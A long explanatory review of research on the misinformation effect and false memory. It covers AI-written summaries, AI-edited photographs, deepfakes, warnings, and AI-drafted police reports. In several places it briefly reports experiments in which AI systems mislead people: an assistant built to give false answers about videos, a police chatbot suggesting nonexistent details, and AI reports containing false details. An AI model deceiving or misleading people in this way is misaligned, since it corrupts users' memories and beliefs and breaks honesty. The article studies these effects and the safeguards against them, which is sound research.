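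Even so, the experiment roughly limits how often such a check could correct a detail like the sign. People who chose the wrong sign at the end either hadn't noticed the error or had deferred to the text despite noticing it. Of the misled people, 44.8% chose correctly, and some of those were guessing, so fewer than half could have corrected the summary with any confidence immediately after reading it. On the earlier estimate, only about 28% could have.

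This is a strong argument against relying on memory to check a summary, but much of it would hold even if reading changed nobody's memory, because someone who never noticed the sign cannot catch a mistake about it. A separate problem is that reading may change what the checker later says. An officer who didn't notice the sign would have had to say so before reading the report, but may afterwards say in good faith that there was a yield sign. A court would then seem to have a report and a witness who agree, when both statements come from the same error. This follows whether the officer has a false memory or only a false belief.

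A recording would help only if people checked it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller and Pierri (2026) had about 900 people answer questions about videos in more than 8,000 tasks. Participants had the video alone, the video and an ordinary AI assistant, or the video and an assistant designed to give false answers. The ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 27–35% when people had not watched the relevant part of the video and by 3–7% when they had. The deceptive assistant reduced accuracy by up to 32%, even though people could consult the video throughout. Many evidently accepted the assistant's answer when they could have checked it. The experiment did not test memory, and people could answer incorrectly without misremembering anything.

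## AI-edited photographs and deepfake videos

In the experiments with chatbots and summaries, the false details were always in words, but pictures can also contain them. Many phones now use AI to remove people from photographs or combine the best parts of several shots, and other tools turn a still photograph into a short video. Someone who later looks at such a picture or video may mistake a false detail in it for part of the event.

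A team at MIT found that AI-edited pictures made people misremember the originals. Researchers at University College Cork found that deepfakes (AI-made videos that show people doing or saying things they never did) produced false memories about as often as plain text did in most of their comparisons. These results conflict less than they first seem to.

### Doctored photographs before generative AI

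In 2002, Kimberley Wade and three colleagues published a variation on the mall study that used a photograph instead of a relative's story. They edited childhood photographs of 20 adults to show each one as a child in the basket of a hot-air balloon, after relatives confirmed that no such ride had happened. The participants looked at the picture over three interviews and did guided-imagery exercises to help them remember the ride. Half came to report a complete or partial memory of it.

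The participants also spent three interviews imagining the ride, so the photograph may not have been what persuaded them. In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Wade therefore gave some people the fake photograph and others a short written account of the same ride, and both groups tried to remember it over a week. The written account produced more false memories, at a rate of 80% compared with 50% for the photograph, according to *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023).

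The usual explanation is that readers have to imagine the ride. They supply the weather, the color of the balloon and the people on the ground, often from their own experience, and can later mistake the resulting image for a memory. A photograph provides many of those details, so there is less to imagine. The mega-analysis of implantation studies is consistent with this explanation, since its highest rate came from people who had a personalized story and imagined the event but saw no doctored photograph.

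Doctored photographs can also change what people say about public events. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, showed Italian participants either real or altered photographs of two protests. According to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*, the study had 299 participants, aged 19 to 84. The researchers added a crowd of onlookers to the picture of a man facing a row of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. They added riot police and a masked protester to a picture of a 2003 anti-war march in Rome.

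People who saw the altered pictures remembered the events as "bigger and more violent than they really were", according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). Those who saw the altered Rome picture recalled more injuries and property damage, and were less willing to join future protests. Few participants can have remembered either event in detail, so many probably used the photograph to fill gaps in their memory. The study also had no group that read about riot police without seeing them.

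Two earlier experiments on cheating at a laboratory task suggest that seeing a doctored video can sometimes influence people more than being told about it. *Face/Off* describes one in which people who watched a doctored video of another participant cheating were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed it as people who had only heard that such a video existed. In the other, people who watched a doctored video of themselves cheating were more likely to come to believe they had done it. Neither result necessarily shows a false memory, because a video is strong evidence and could persuade people to sign a statement or believe they had cheated even if they remembered nothing.

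### Pictures and their edited versions

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, again including Loftus, tested AI edits of pictures that people had seen only minutes earlier. The researchers told 200 American adults that they would see some pictures and then "filtered" versions of them, and would give feedback on the filter. Participants had two minutes to flip through 24 pictures, including politicians shaking hands, views from a trip, a wedding and an astronaut's portrait. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes.

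The second set of pictures differed between four groups of 50. The control group saw the same unedited images again. Another group saw a set in which the researchers had changed 12 of the 24 images with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools. For example, they altered a woman's expression, removed signs of melting ice, changed the time of day and added a military vehicle. The other two groups saw five-second videos made with Luma's Dream Machine, an AI video generator, from the unedited set for one group and the edited set for the other.

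Finally, everyone answered one question about each original picture, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. A copy of the picture with the key detail masked showed them which one the question meant. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. These are the results for the 12 pictures that had an edited version, with net effects in percentage points:

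| Second set | False memories (%) | Correct answers (%) | Net effect on false memories | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images (control) | 18.9 | 66.2 | – | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited images | 23.7 | 58.2 | 4.8 | 4.38 |
| AI-edited images | 31.4 | 53.9 | 12.5 | 5.03 |
| Videos of AI-edited images | 38.7 | 43.8 | 19.8 | 5.41 |

Videos of edited images produced 2.05 times as many false memories as the control condition, and people were 1.19 times as confident in them. Both groups that saw edits had significantly more false memories than the control group. The four groups did not differ on the 12 pictures that the researchers had not altered, so the groups were probably similar to begin with.

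How much the video format added is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of false memories between edited images and videos of them, or between unedited images and videos of those. But participants gave significantly fewer correct answers after seeing videos of edited images than after seeing the edited images themselves. Averaged over the two comparisons, video added about six points of false memories, with a margin of error of about five, so animation probably does some harm. Editing added nearly 14 points on average, more than twice as much. Editing and animation show little sign of amplifying each other, because their separate net effects (12.5 and 4.8) add up to almost the 19.8 found for both together.

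The confidence result may partly reflect how confidence was scored. Scores varied almost twice as much in the control group as in the group that saw edited images. This would be expected if participants with no false memories were scored as zero, since the control group had more of them. Six zeros among 49 people would be enough to lower an average of 5.2 to 4.5. If so, people in the control group who had a false memory were nearly as sure of it as those who had watched the altered videos.

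### People, objects and surroundings

The researchers also sorted edits by what they changed. These are the percentages of false memories for each kind:

| Second set | People | Objects | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images (control) | 19.0 | 15.6 | 9.5 |
| Videos of unedited images | 24.0 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| AI-edited images | 41.8 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Videos of AI-edited images | 45.3 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

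Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that edits to people cause the most false memories. They also conclude that memory for surroundings is more vulnerable to AI, because false memories of surroundings rose by the largest multiple. They report that multiple as 2.2, but their averages give 3.5. However, a large multiple is easier to reach from a low starting rate. In percentage points, the net effects of videos of edited images were similar, at 26 for people, 24 for surroundings and 21 for objects.

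Judging by the percentages, each category also contained only three pictures, so the ranking could easily change with different ones. One contrast stands out. A still image with an edited object misled people only about five percentage points more often than the control image, while the video of that image misled them 21 points more often. Perhaps a moving military vehicle is harder to overlook than a parked one, but three pictures are too few to tell.

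Pictures of daily life, news and documentary subjects showed the same general pattern. Younger people had somewhat more false memories. The researchers call this effect small, but someone 30 years younger had roughly one extra false memory out of 12, while watching videos of edited images added about 2.4. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor distrust of official information made a significant difference.

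### What the control group saw

The control group saw the correct details twice, but people who saw edited images saw them only once. A second look at a smiling bride should make it easier to remember that she was smiling. The 12.5-point net effect of edited images therefore combines the benefit of the control group's reminder with the harm from the edit, as with the AI summaries of the traffic accident.

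A neutral group would have seen the second set with the key details masked, or no second set. If harm accounted for about three-quarters of the gap, as in the 1978 traffic-sign experiment, the net effect would fall to about 9 points for edited images and 15 for videos of them. Those effects would still be substantial for a few seconds' exposure to each picture.

The test also cannot show why people gave wrong answers. One person might clearly remember a bride who was not smiling, without realising this was the second picture of her. Another might not have noticed her expression in the first picture and assumed the filter had not changed it. A third might remember both versions but forget which came first. The researchers counted all three as false memories. Letting people choose between the first picture, the second, both and neither would have separated some of these cases. In Lindsay and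 Johnson's experiment, such a question removed the error.

People were especially likely to confuse the two sets because they looked so similar and came only minutes apart. The short delay could also have protected people, since the originals were still fresh in memory. Nobody tested the participants again later, so how long these errors last is unknown.

The pictures were also of strangers and public figures. Someone who attended a wedding remembers the music, the food, the conversation and the bride's face, and so has far more to compare a photograph with than someone who only saw a picture for five seconds. They are also likely to look at the photograph many more times over the years, while the rest of the memory fades. The experiment does not show which of these matters more. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest testing people who edit their own pictures, since they may eventually forget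 that they made the edits.

All four groups saw a label that described the second set as AI-enhanced. The researchers rightly conclude that such labels may not be enough, but without an unlabelled group they cannot tell whether the label helped. The label also didn't specify what might have changed. *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* (2018) tested much more obvious signs of editing. Some participants saw a doctored photograph of protesters and unrest at the 2012 Olympic torch relay or the 2011 royal wedding, and others saw a version with a written disclaimer or deliberately clumsy editing. The study concludes that a picture can influence beliefs about the past even when it is plainly not credible, perhaps because it makes the scene familiar and easy to imagine.

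### Deepfakes and plain text

The Cork experiments compare deepfakes with the same falsehoods in writing. Gillian Murphy, who also led the Irish replication of the mall study, led most of them. In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn (2022) showed 682 people fake news stories as text alone, text with a photograph or text with a deepfake video. People rated the deepfakes convincing and dangerous, and some later said they remembered the invented events. However, the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than text alone or with a photograph.

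The *Face/Off* experiment used films. Its 436 participants answered questions about six supposed remakes, four real and two invented. They read a sentence or two about each one, and for half of the remakes they also watched a clip. The clips of the invented remakes were deepfakes that hobbyists had posted online. These are the percentages of people whom the researchers counted as remembering each invented film:

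| Invented remake | Text and deepfake | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 75 | 70 |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 42 | 44 |
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40 | 39 |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 39 | 45 |

The average false-memory rate was about 49% in both formats. Each film had only about 100 people per format, but the combined results make it unlikely that the deepfakes raised the rate by more than about seven percentage points.

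The 49% figure is much weaker evidence of false memories than it seems. Participants could say they had seen the whole remake, seen clips or trailers, or only heard of it, and the researchers counted all three answers as false memories. Someone who had just watched a clip could truthfully say they had seen one. About as many people said they knew the invented films as said they knew a real one, the remake of *Total Recall* (43% to 49%). After the researchers mentioned that some of the films might be fake, participants rated the invented ones 30 out of 100 for being real, compared with 66 for the real ones. For many participants, the "memory" was probably a vague sense of having come across the film.

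These weaknesses barely undermine the comparison between formats. If anything, the answer about clips should have inflated the deepfake figures, but they were still no higher.

### Home-made political deepfakes

The most recent of these experiments produced less clear-cut results. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), an undergraduate with no special training used tools anyone could find online to make deepfakes of fabricated scandals about Irish politicians. The researchers then presented 443 people with the fake stories as video, audio or text, mixed in with true news.

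Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*, reports that 6% of people remembered the invented event after reading text, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better-quality deepfake made with a paid service. Alone, these figures suggest that video works better than text and that higher quality helps. The researchers concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text, which leaves open the possibility of an advantage in some cases.

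A larger Cork study found no such gap. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories of interviews* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people, in which fake interviews showed politicians saying damaging things about housing. The false-memory rate was 23% for deepfakes and 22% for text. If about half the participants saw each format, the margin of error on that difference is roughly four points. The 25% for the paid deepfake should therefore be replicated before anyone relies on it.

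The effects on voting were even less consistent. In the 2025 experiment, a fake story about Simon Harris, then a senior government minister, lowered people's stated willingness to vote for him, but one about the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect. Hedrih gives the drop for Harris as 23% with the paid deepfake and 31% with audio alone, while the paper's abstract gives a reduction of up to 20%. In the larger study, text lowered voting intention by 13% and deepfakes by only 4%. A story's content and the politician involved seem to matter at least as much as the format.

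In the 2025 experiment, 76% to 78% of participants identified the fake stories once the researchers raised the possibility that some were fake, although a third also labelled a true story as fake. The researchers then explained which stories they had invented. A week later, they tested 300 people in a follow-up and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. Between 86% and 92% could identify the fake story from the first session. A clear explanation soon afterwards evidently undid most of the effect, but people who see a deepfake online seldom get one.

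Results from outside Cork are mixed. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real*, found deepfakes about as believable as the same misinformation in text or audio, but did not test memory. Singh and Tomar (2026) reported that Indian students who watched fake news on video were more confident in their memories than students who read it. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review by a team that included some of the Cork researchers, covered 22 studies of deepfakes published up to April 2024. Only six compared deepfakes with another format, and two of those found the deepfakes more vivid and credible. Two of the 22 measured memory, both by the Cork group, and none followed people up later.

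### Two different comparisons

The MIT team compared edited pictures with unedited ones, so their experiment measures the effect of a false detail in a picture. The Cork researchers gave both groups the falsehood but varied the format, so their experiments measure what video adds to text. An edited photograph can plant many false memories even if a written sentence would plant just as many. Ching and colleagues make the same point about the balloon and protest photographs, which had large effects but were not compared with written versions.

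In the MIT experiment's small comparison of still images and videos, the false detail mattered more than the animation, which fits the Cork findings reasonably well. Words can also distort memories of pictures about as much as edited images do. In the last of the 1978 experiments, a misleading written description lowered accuracy about a set of slides by 15.5 points compared with a description that left the detail out. In the MIT experiment, edited images lowered correct answers by 12.3 points compared with the originals. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but nothing in these figures suggests that pictures distort memory more than words do.

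The Cork finding is limited because the deepfakes in both the film experiment and the 2022 experiment came with the same text that the other group read. If that text had already persuaded most of the people who were open to persuasion, a video could add little. The experiments show that adding a deepfake to a story makes little difference, but they didn't compare a deepfake alone with a story alone.

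The studies also tested different kinds of memory. The Cork participants said whether they remembered a film or news event that never existed, and a headline is enough to make such a thing sound familiar. The MIT participants answered questions about details of pictures they had seen. A written claim that the bride was not smiling might prompt people to check it against their memory, whereas an edited photograph can show the same thing without drawing attention to it. Pictures could therefore distort memory more than text does for small visual details, but not for whole events. An experimenter could test this by repeating the MIT study with an extra group that reads captions containing the same false details instead of seeing a second set of pictures.

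## What strengthens the effect and what protects against it

The size of the misinformation effect varies widely between experiments. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts the average at 0.735 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But if the true effects follow a bell curve with the variance that the meta-analysis reports, roughly one in five would be zero or negative.

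Discrepancy detection explains some of this variation, because people who notice that an account conflicts with their memory can reject the false detail. To notice the conflict, they must remember the event well enough and pay attention to the account, so anything that weakens their memory or attention should make them more likely to accept the false detail.

### Weak memories and quick reading

Memories fade with time, and in the 1978 traffic-sign research, misleading information distorted memory most when it came long after the slides. A delay of a few minutes may be too short to matter. In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) found that people accepted no more false details when a misleading account came 20 minutes after a slide show than when it came immediately.

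A memory can also be poor from the start. Loftus and colleagues describe experiments in which people who were drunk or short of sleep during an event were more likely to accept false details about it later. However, a meta-analysis found that drinking did not significantly increase the number of wrong details people recalled. People who are drunk when they encounter the misinformation can be more resistant to it, presumably because they take in less of it.

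Minor details should be at greater risk than central ones, because people usually remember them less well. *When Misinformation Improves Memory* (Putnam, Sungkhasettee and Roediger, 2017) found that people misled about a detail chose the false version less often if people who had not been misled remembered that detail better (a correlation of −0.55). The correlation exaggerates how much good memory protects people, because those who have forgotten a detail also choose wrong answers when nobody has misled them. The fifty-year meta-analysis found larger effects in studies where the control group was more accurate, as Payne and colleagues did in 1994. Misinformation probably adds the most errors for details that people remember well enough to answer correctly on their own, but not well enough to notice a change.

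Tousignant and colleagues studied attention by timing people as they read. In their first experiment, 180 students saw slides of a thief taking a woman's wallet, then read an account of the theft one sentence at a time. Half read an account with seven details changed. These students chose the false version of a detail 44% of the time, compared with 29% for the controls.

In a second test, students were asked where each detail had come from. Misled students who wrongly attributed five false details to the slides had spent an average of 7.6 seconds reading each critical sentence, compared with 10.1 seconds for those who made one such error. The overall correlation was weak, at 0.25, and on the first test reading time was not significantly related to accuracy.

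Slow readers might simply be more careful people, so the researchers then told students how fast to read. The account now contained one error, which gave the victim's friend black hair instead of red. When the experimenter asked about discrepancies, only 11% of the 45 students told to read slowly mentioned the error, and none of the 45 told to read quickly did. In a final experiment with 180 students, those told to read slowly were also more resistant to the false detail.

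The wording of a question can also draw attention away from a false detail. In a 1981 experiment by Loftus, people were more likely to accept a nonexistent moustache when it was mentioned in passing in a question about whether the intruder had spoken to the professor than when the question was about the moustache's color. The police chatbot similarly mentioned the robbers' nonexistent car in a question about a security camera.

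### Repetition and trust in the source

Repetition makes a false detail more familiar. Loftus and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment on this by Mitchell and Zaragoza. People watched a film of a burglary and a police chase, then answered questions that suggested false details, such as a gun, either once or three times. Details suggested three times misled people more than details suggested once, especially when the suggestions came in different forms.

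People are also more careful when a source has an obvious reason to mislead them. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) cites a 1980 experiment in which the effect practically disappeared when the false account of a car accident came from the driver's lawyer.

General doubts about a source seem to help less. An AI label did not stop the misleading traffic summary from influencing people. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a standard disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading. The disclaimer did not change how much a biased article influenced people's reasoning, according to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* The experiment did not measure memory. Knowing that an account comes from the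 driver's lawyer gives people a reason to doubt particular claims, but neither the label nor the disclaimer did so.

### Recalling the event first

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, found that recalling an event soon afterwards made people more susceptible to later misinformation. This is surprising because recalling something usually strengthens the memory, which ought to protect it.

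In one experiment, 36 students watched about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half of them then answered 24 questions about it, without learning whether their answers were right, while the other half played Tetris. Everyone later heard an eight-minute recap that got eight of the 24 details wrong. For example, it said that a terrorist had knocked out a flight attendant with a chloroform rag, when he had used a syringe. On the final test, students who had answered the early questions reported the false details about 20 percentage points more often than the others. The difference was about the same among 60 older adults, whose average age was over 70.

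In another experiment, 48 students had to report every answer they could remember, whether it came from the episode or the recap. Those who had taken the early test recalled the false details 21 percentage points more often, but they recalled the original details about as well as the other students (54% and 52%). The early test therefore seems mainly to have helped students learn the false details.

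The researchers suggest that the questions made those details stand out when the recap mentioned them. Students who had struggled with a question may also have taken the recap as the correct answer. Another explanation is that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to disrupt, though the researchers call their evidence for this tentative. The early test improved recall of the original details by 13 points when the recap left them out, but most of this benefit disappeared when the recap contradicted them.

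This result may not apply to every kind of recall. The fifty-year meta-analysis found that testing did not significantly change the size of the misinformation effect. Chan and his co-authors also mention a 2001 study in which people who described the event in their own words did not become more suggestible, perhaps because they never mentioned the details the experimenters later changed. Writing an open-ended account may therefore be safer than answering a list of questions, and it leaves a record to compare with later versions.

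### Noticing and remembering a contradiction

A false detail can even improve memory of the true one. In each of two experiments by Putnam and colleagues, 72 students watched six slide shows and read a description of each. The description of a car break-in, for example, might say that the thief found $20 bills when the slides had shown $1 bills. Other details were correct or neutral. The researchers told half of the students to press a key whenever a sentence contradicted the slides.

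When these students missed the contradiction, false details made them less accurate than neutral wording did. When they noticed it, they were as accurate as with neutral wording in the first experiment and more accurate in the second. Students who still remembered at the final test that a detail had changed were more accurate than with neutral wording in both experiments. Reading "$20" presumably reminded them of the $1 bills, giving them extra practice at recalling the slide. Remembering that the two versions differed then helped them tell which one came from the slide.

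People are more likely to notice a change in something they already remember well, which could explain part of this benefit. Remembering the change still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for how memorable each detail was, but they could not randomly assign people to notice a contradiction.

Students told to look for contradictions caught 44% of the false details in the first experiment and 40% in the second. They also flagged 17% of the correct statements, and overall they did no better on the final test than students without those instructions. At the rates from the first experiment, someone checking a report with five wrong statements and 45 correct ones would catch about two of the errors and challenge seven or eight of the correct statements.

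One obvious error can make people suspicious of the rest of an account. Putnam and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which 21 of 23 people rejected a blatantly false detail and then rejected subtler ones too. An account with no obvious errors may therefore mislead people more than an account with one.

### Warnings before and after

Higham (2017) explains that a warning before misinformation gives people a chance to spot it as they read. In a 1982 experiment, Greene, Flynn and Loftus told some people that the police cadet who wrote a report was inexperienced. Those warned just before reading the report read it more slowly and were more accurate afterwards, but the same warning did not help people who had already read it.

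Later research is more favorable to warnings after the event. Blank and Launay combined 25 papers in which people received a warning immediately before the memory test, when they had already read or heard the false details. These are the average percentages from the studies that compared a warning with no warning:

| Measure | Warning | Misled group (%) | Control group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
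| Remembered the original detail | None | 51.5 | 74.7 | 23.2 |
| Remembered the original detail | After misinformation | 63.3 | 71.4 | 8.1 |
| Accepted the false detail | None | 42.3 | 17.7 | 24.6 |
| Accepted the false detail | After misinformation | 28.5 | 19.5 | 9.1 |

The warning removed a little under two-thirds of the effect on both measures. With the warning, misled people remembered 11.8 points more of the original details, while the control group remembered 3.3 points less, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

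Blank and Launay also express the result as an odds ratio, here the control group's odds of answering correctly divided by the misled group's. Warnings reduced it from 3.40 to 1.47, which they describe as a reduction to 43% of the original effect. But an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so by this method even a warning that eliminated the effect would appear to leave 29% of it. The gaps in the table are easier to interpret.

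Warnings that false details might be present were not significantly less effective than warnings that they definitely were present. This matters because police officers and other interviewers seldom know what a witness has already heard. The most effective warnings explained that the experimenters had planted false details and why, and they left no significant misinformation effect. Only three papers tested such warnings, and their advantage over other warnings was less certain in a stricter analysis.

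*Protecting against misinformation* reports that an extended warning also eliminated the influence of another witness's errors, while two other techniques only reduced it.

The meta-analysis covered only warnings given after misinformation, so it cannot show which timing is better. Loftus and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Karanian and others in which warnings given before or after the misinformation improved accuracy by similar amounts. People saw an event and then heard misinformation about it in audio clips. Warnings increased activity in brain regions associated with vision and reduced it in regions associated with hearing, which suggests people relied more on what they had seen. According to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020), the study also showed that an early warning can reduce errors when witnesses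 testify more than once. That could make it safer to question witnesses soon after an event.

Neither kind of warning works in all conditions. The review by Loftus and colleagues reports that early warnings can lose their effect after a long delay. It also describes a study in which a warning given immediately after misinformation worked when people had encountered the false detail once, but not when they had encountered it repeatedly.

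### Reversing memories of whole events

Warnings are usually about a particular account, but people with a false childhood memory may not know that anyone suggested it. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues tried to undo such memories without telling people which ones were false. Inverse reports that the study had 52 participants with a median age of 23.

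*Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which interviewers asked participants on three occasions about plausible events that had not happened, such as getting lost or being in a car accident. Parents supplied the events, and interviewers told participants that the stories came from their parents. For some events, the suggestion was mild, and interviewers added little further pressure. For others, it was heavy, and they encouraged participants to picture the scene, praised any details they produced and urged them to try harder. The paper reports that 27% of participants formed a false memory or belief under mild suggestion and 56% under heavy suggestion.

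In the fourth session, interviewers explained that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story as well as from experience. In the fifth, they explained that people can develop false memories, especially when they are repeatedly asked to remember something. False-memory rates fell to about 15% and 25%, the same as in the first interview. The explanations had less effect on true memories. A year later, after the researchers had revealed which events were false, the rate was 5%.

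These results show that many suggested memories are reversible, but the interviewers had also stopped pressing people to remember. Everyone seems to have received both explanations, so the study cannot show how much each contributed or how far the memories would have weakened without them. The rates fell back to 15% and 25%, which reversed only the increase since the first interview, and some people still reported a false event.

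Bücken and colleagues found no benefit from a similar approach. They asked 294 people which childhood events had happened to them. Later, they presented each person with five events the person had supposedly confirmed, including one the person had denied. At first, 18.4% reported a false memory or belief. Before a third session, the researchers trained some participants to judge where memories come from, and the researchers then repeated the false claim. Afterwards, 35 of 137 trained people and 35 of 139 untrained people made a false report, about a quarter of each group.

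The suggestion seemed to come from the participants' own earlier answers, so thinking about outside influences may have given them no reason to doubt it. Also, most false reports were beliefs without a memory. Only 11 people across both groups had a false memory after the training, too few to show whether the training could reverse one.

General education about memory has slightly reduced the effect of misinformation on memory for details of a witnessed event. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments in which misled people who watched an educational video answered 64% and 62% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 59% and 56% for those who watched an unrelated video. These gains are about half the average gain from a direct warning, but an interviewer can show such a video without knowing whether a witness has been misled. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation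 effect* (2024) reports that instructions of this kind also made people less overconfident in the answers they were most sure of.

### Checking an AI-written police report

Police officers could use some of these protections when they review AI-written reports. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the most automated system drafts the report without the officer's direct involvement, so the officer may read the AI's version before trying to recall the event.

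In their 2026 experiment, Spearing and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The participants then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The researchers tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage.

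The false details significantly impaired memory and changed how people perceived the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police. In the journal abstract, the researchers call the safeguards "largely effective" at reducing these effects. In their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they say the safeguards provided "partial protection".

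These descriptions are compatible if the safeguards removed most of the harm but not all of it. Either would fit the average warning in Blank and Launay's meta-analysis, which removed a little under two-thirds of the effect. Neither abstract gives an effect size, so the difference in wording doesn't show how much harm remained. The study was also fairly small for measuring this. If the researchers divided the participants evenly among six groups, with each version of the report read alone or with one of the two safeguards, each group would have 72 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a modest remaining effect.

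Participants in the study of AI traffic summaries were not told to look for mistakes. Judging by the error-monitoring result, looking for them helps, but Putnam and colleagues' students missed more than half of the false details even when they were looking. The police-report participants also read about the incident instead of seeing it. A real officer might have a more detailed memory of it, or might have been too busy to notice the same details.

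Footage can supply details that a person never noticed or has forgotten. It is most useful when someone can check it against the report, because memory of footage can change too. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) considered what happens when an officer's report conflicts with body-camera footage. According to Discover, false police reports and personal biases can make people remember things that such footage never showed.

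### Rejecting a false detail and recovering the true one

Slow reading, early warnings and error monitoring can stop people from accepting a false detail. They work best when people remember the event well enough to notice a conflict. Later warnings and explanations of how memory works can partly reverse the effect, provided people still know or suspect where the detail came from. Footage of the event can help at either stage because it does not depend on memory.

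People who reject a false detail do not always remember the true one. Someone who realises that "screwdriver" came from a written description may remember the hammer, or may have no idea which tool the man used. On a test with only two choices, they can answer correctly just by rejecting the screwdriver. But in Blank and Launay's meta-analysis, only four of the 40 results for original memory after a warning came from such tests, and about 40% came from tests in which people had to recall the detail themselves. The improvement after warnings therefore suggests that many misled people could still retrieve the original detail. At most, a warning could lead people who had never noticed that detail to say "I don't know" instead of confidently giving a wrong answer.

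## When a changed memory changes a later judgement

Someone who wrongly remembers that the maintenance man left the chair broken might think worse of him, but wrongly remembering that he used a screwdriver gives them no reason to change their opinion. Most misinformation experiments test only whether people remember the detail correctly, so they can't show whether a false memory changes how people judge an experience.

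The AI experiments provide limited evidence that a changed memory changes later judgements. False details in an AI-written police report changed how people perceived the incident as well as what they remembered. Fake stories made some people less willing to vote for Irish politicians, and some people said that invented film remakes were better than the originals. But a damaging story can lose a politician votes without changing anyone's memory. Older studies without AI are more useful because participants judged something they had experienced themselves.

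### An advertisement after the tasting

Braun (1999), in *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory*, tested whether advertising can change how people remember a product they have already tried. People tasted orange juice, some of it deliberately poor. Some of them then saw an advertisement praising the brand's taste, and everyone later described the juice they had drunk. Those who had seen the advertisement remembered the juice as better than those who had not.

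Braun treats this as a failure of source monitoring, in which people confuse the advertisement's words and images with their own memory of the taste. That is plausible, since few people can remember a flavour precisely or readily describe it. But the advertisement may instead have improved their opinion of the brand and led them to infer that the juice must have been decent. In that case, the judgement changed before the memory did. Asking people about the juice afterwards can't show which changed first.

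Champlin, Riling and Jasper (2024) note in *Individual Differences in Orange Juice Evaluation* that advertising seen before a tasting can also contaminate memory. Unlike an advertisement seen afterwards, though, an earlier one might change how the juice tastes at the time.

### Witnesses who hear that they chose correctly

In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published experiments in which people saw a crime on video and then tried to pick the culprit from a set of photographs. The culprit was not in the set, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter told some witnesses "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was a different person, and told the rest nothing. Witnesses who received the confirmation later recalled being more certain when they chose, having a better view of the culprit and paying more attention than the other witnesses did.

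The experimenter gave confirmatory feedback, as the police chatbot did in the robbery experiment, but said nothing about the witnesses' view or attention, so they had no false details about either to absorb.

Wells, Olson and Charman, in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (2003), repeated the experiment with 253 students and varied the timing. The students watched a one-minute video of a man dropping a bomb down an air shaft, then chose from six photographs. These are the average ratings, with certainty as a percentage and the rest on a scale from 0 to 10:

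| Rating | No feedback, asked at once | Confirmation, asked at once | No feedback, asked after 48 hours | Confirmation at once, asked after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty when choosing | 37 | 64 | 44 | 76 |
| View of the man | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Attention to his face | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Ease of choosing | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Willingness to testify | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 |

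The measure in the last row is the closest to a decision, and confirmation raised it by about two points immediately and by more than three points two days later. Confirmation also had an effect when the experimenter waited 48 hours to give it, and recalled certainty then averaged 71%. The researchers had expected witnesses to be more resistant by then because they would have had time to form their own views. With about 28 people in most groups, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate effect of delay, but the effect of the feedback clearly did not wear off in two days.

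Wells and Bradfield propose that witnesses don't form a clear memory of how certain they felt or how well they saw. When asked, they infer an answer from what they now know, reasoning, for example, that they picked the right man and so must have had a good view. An experiment Wells and Bradfield published in 1999 supports this. Witnesses who spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, view and attention before hearing the feedback were largely unaffected by it, because they had already formed an opinion and could remember it.

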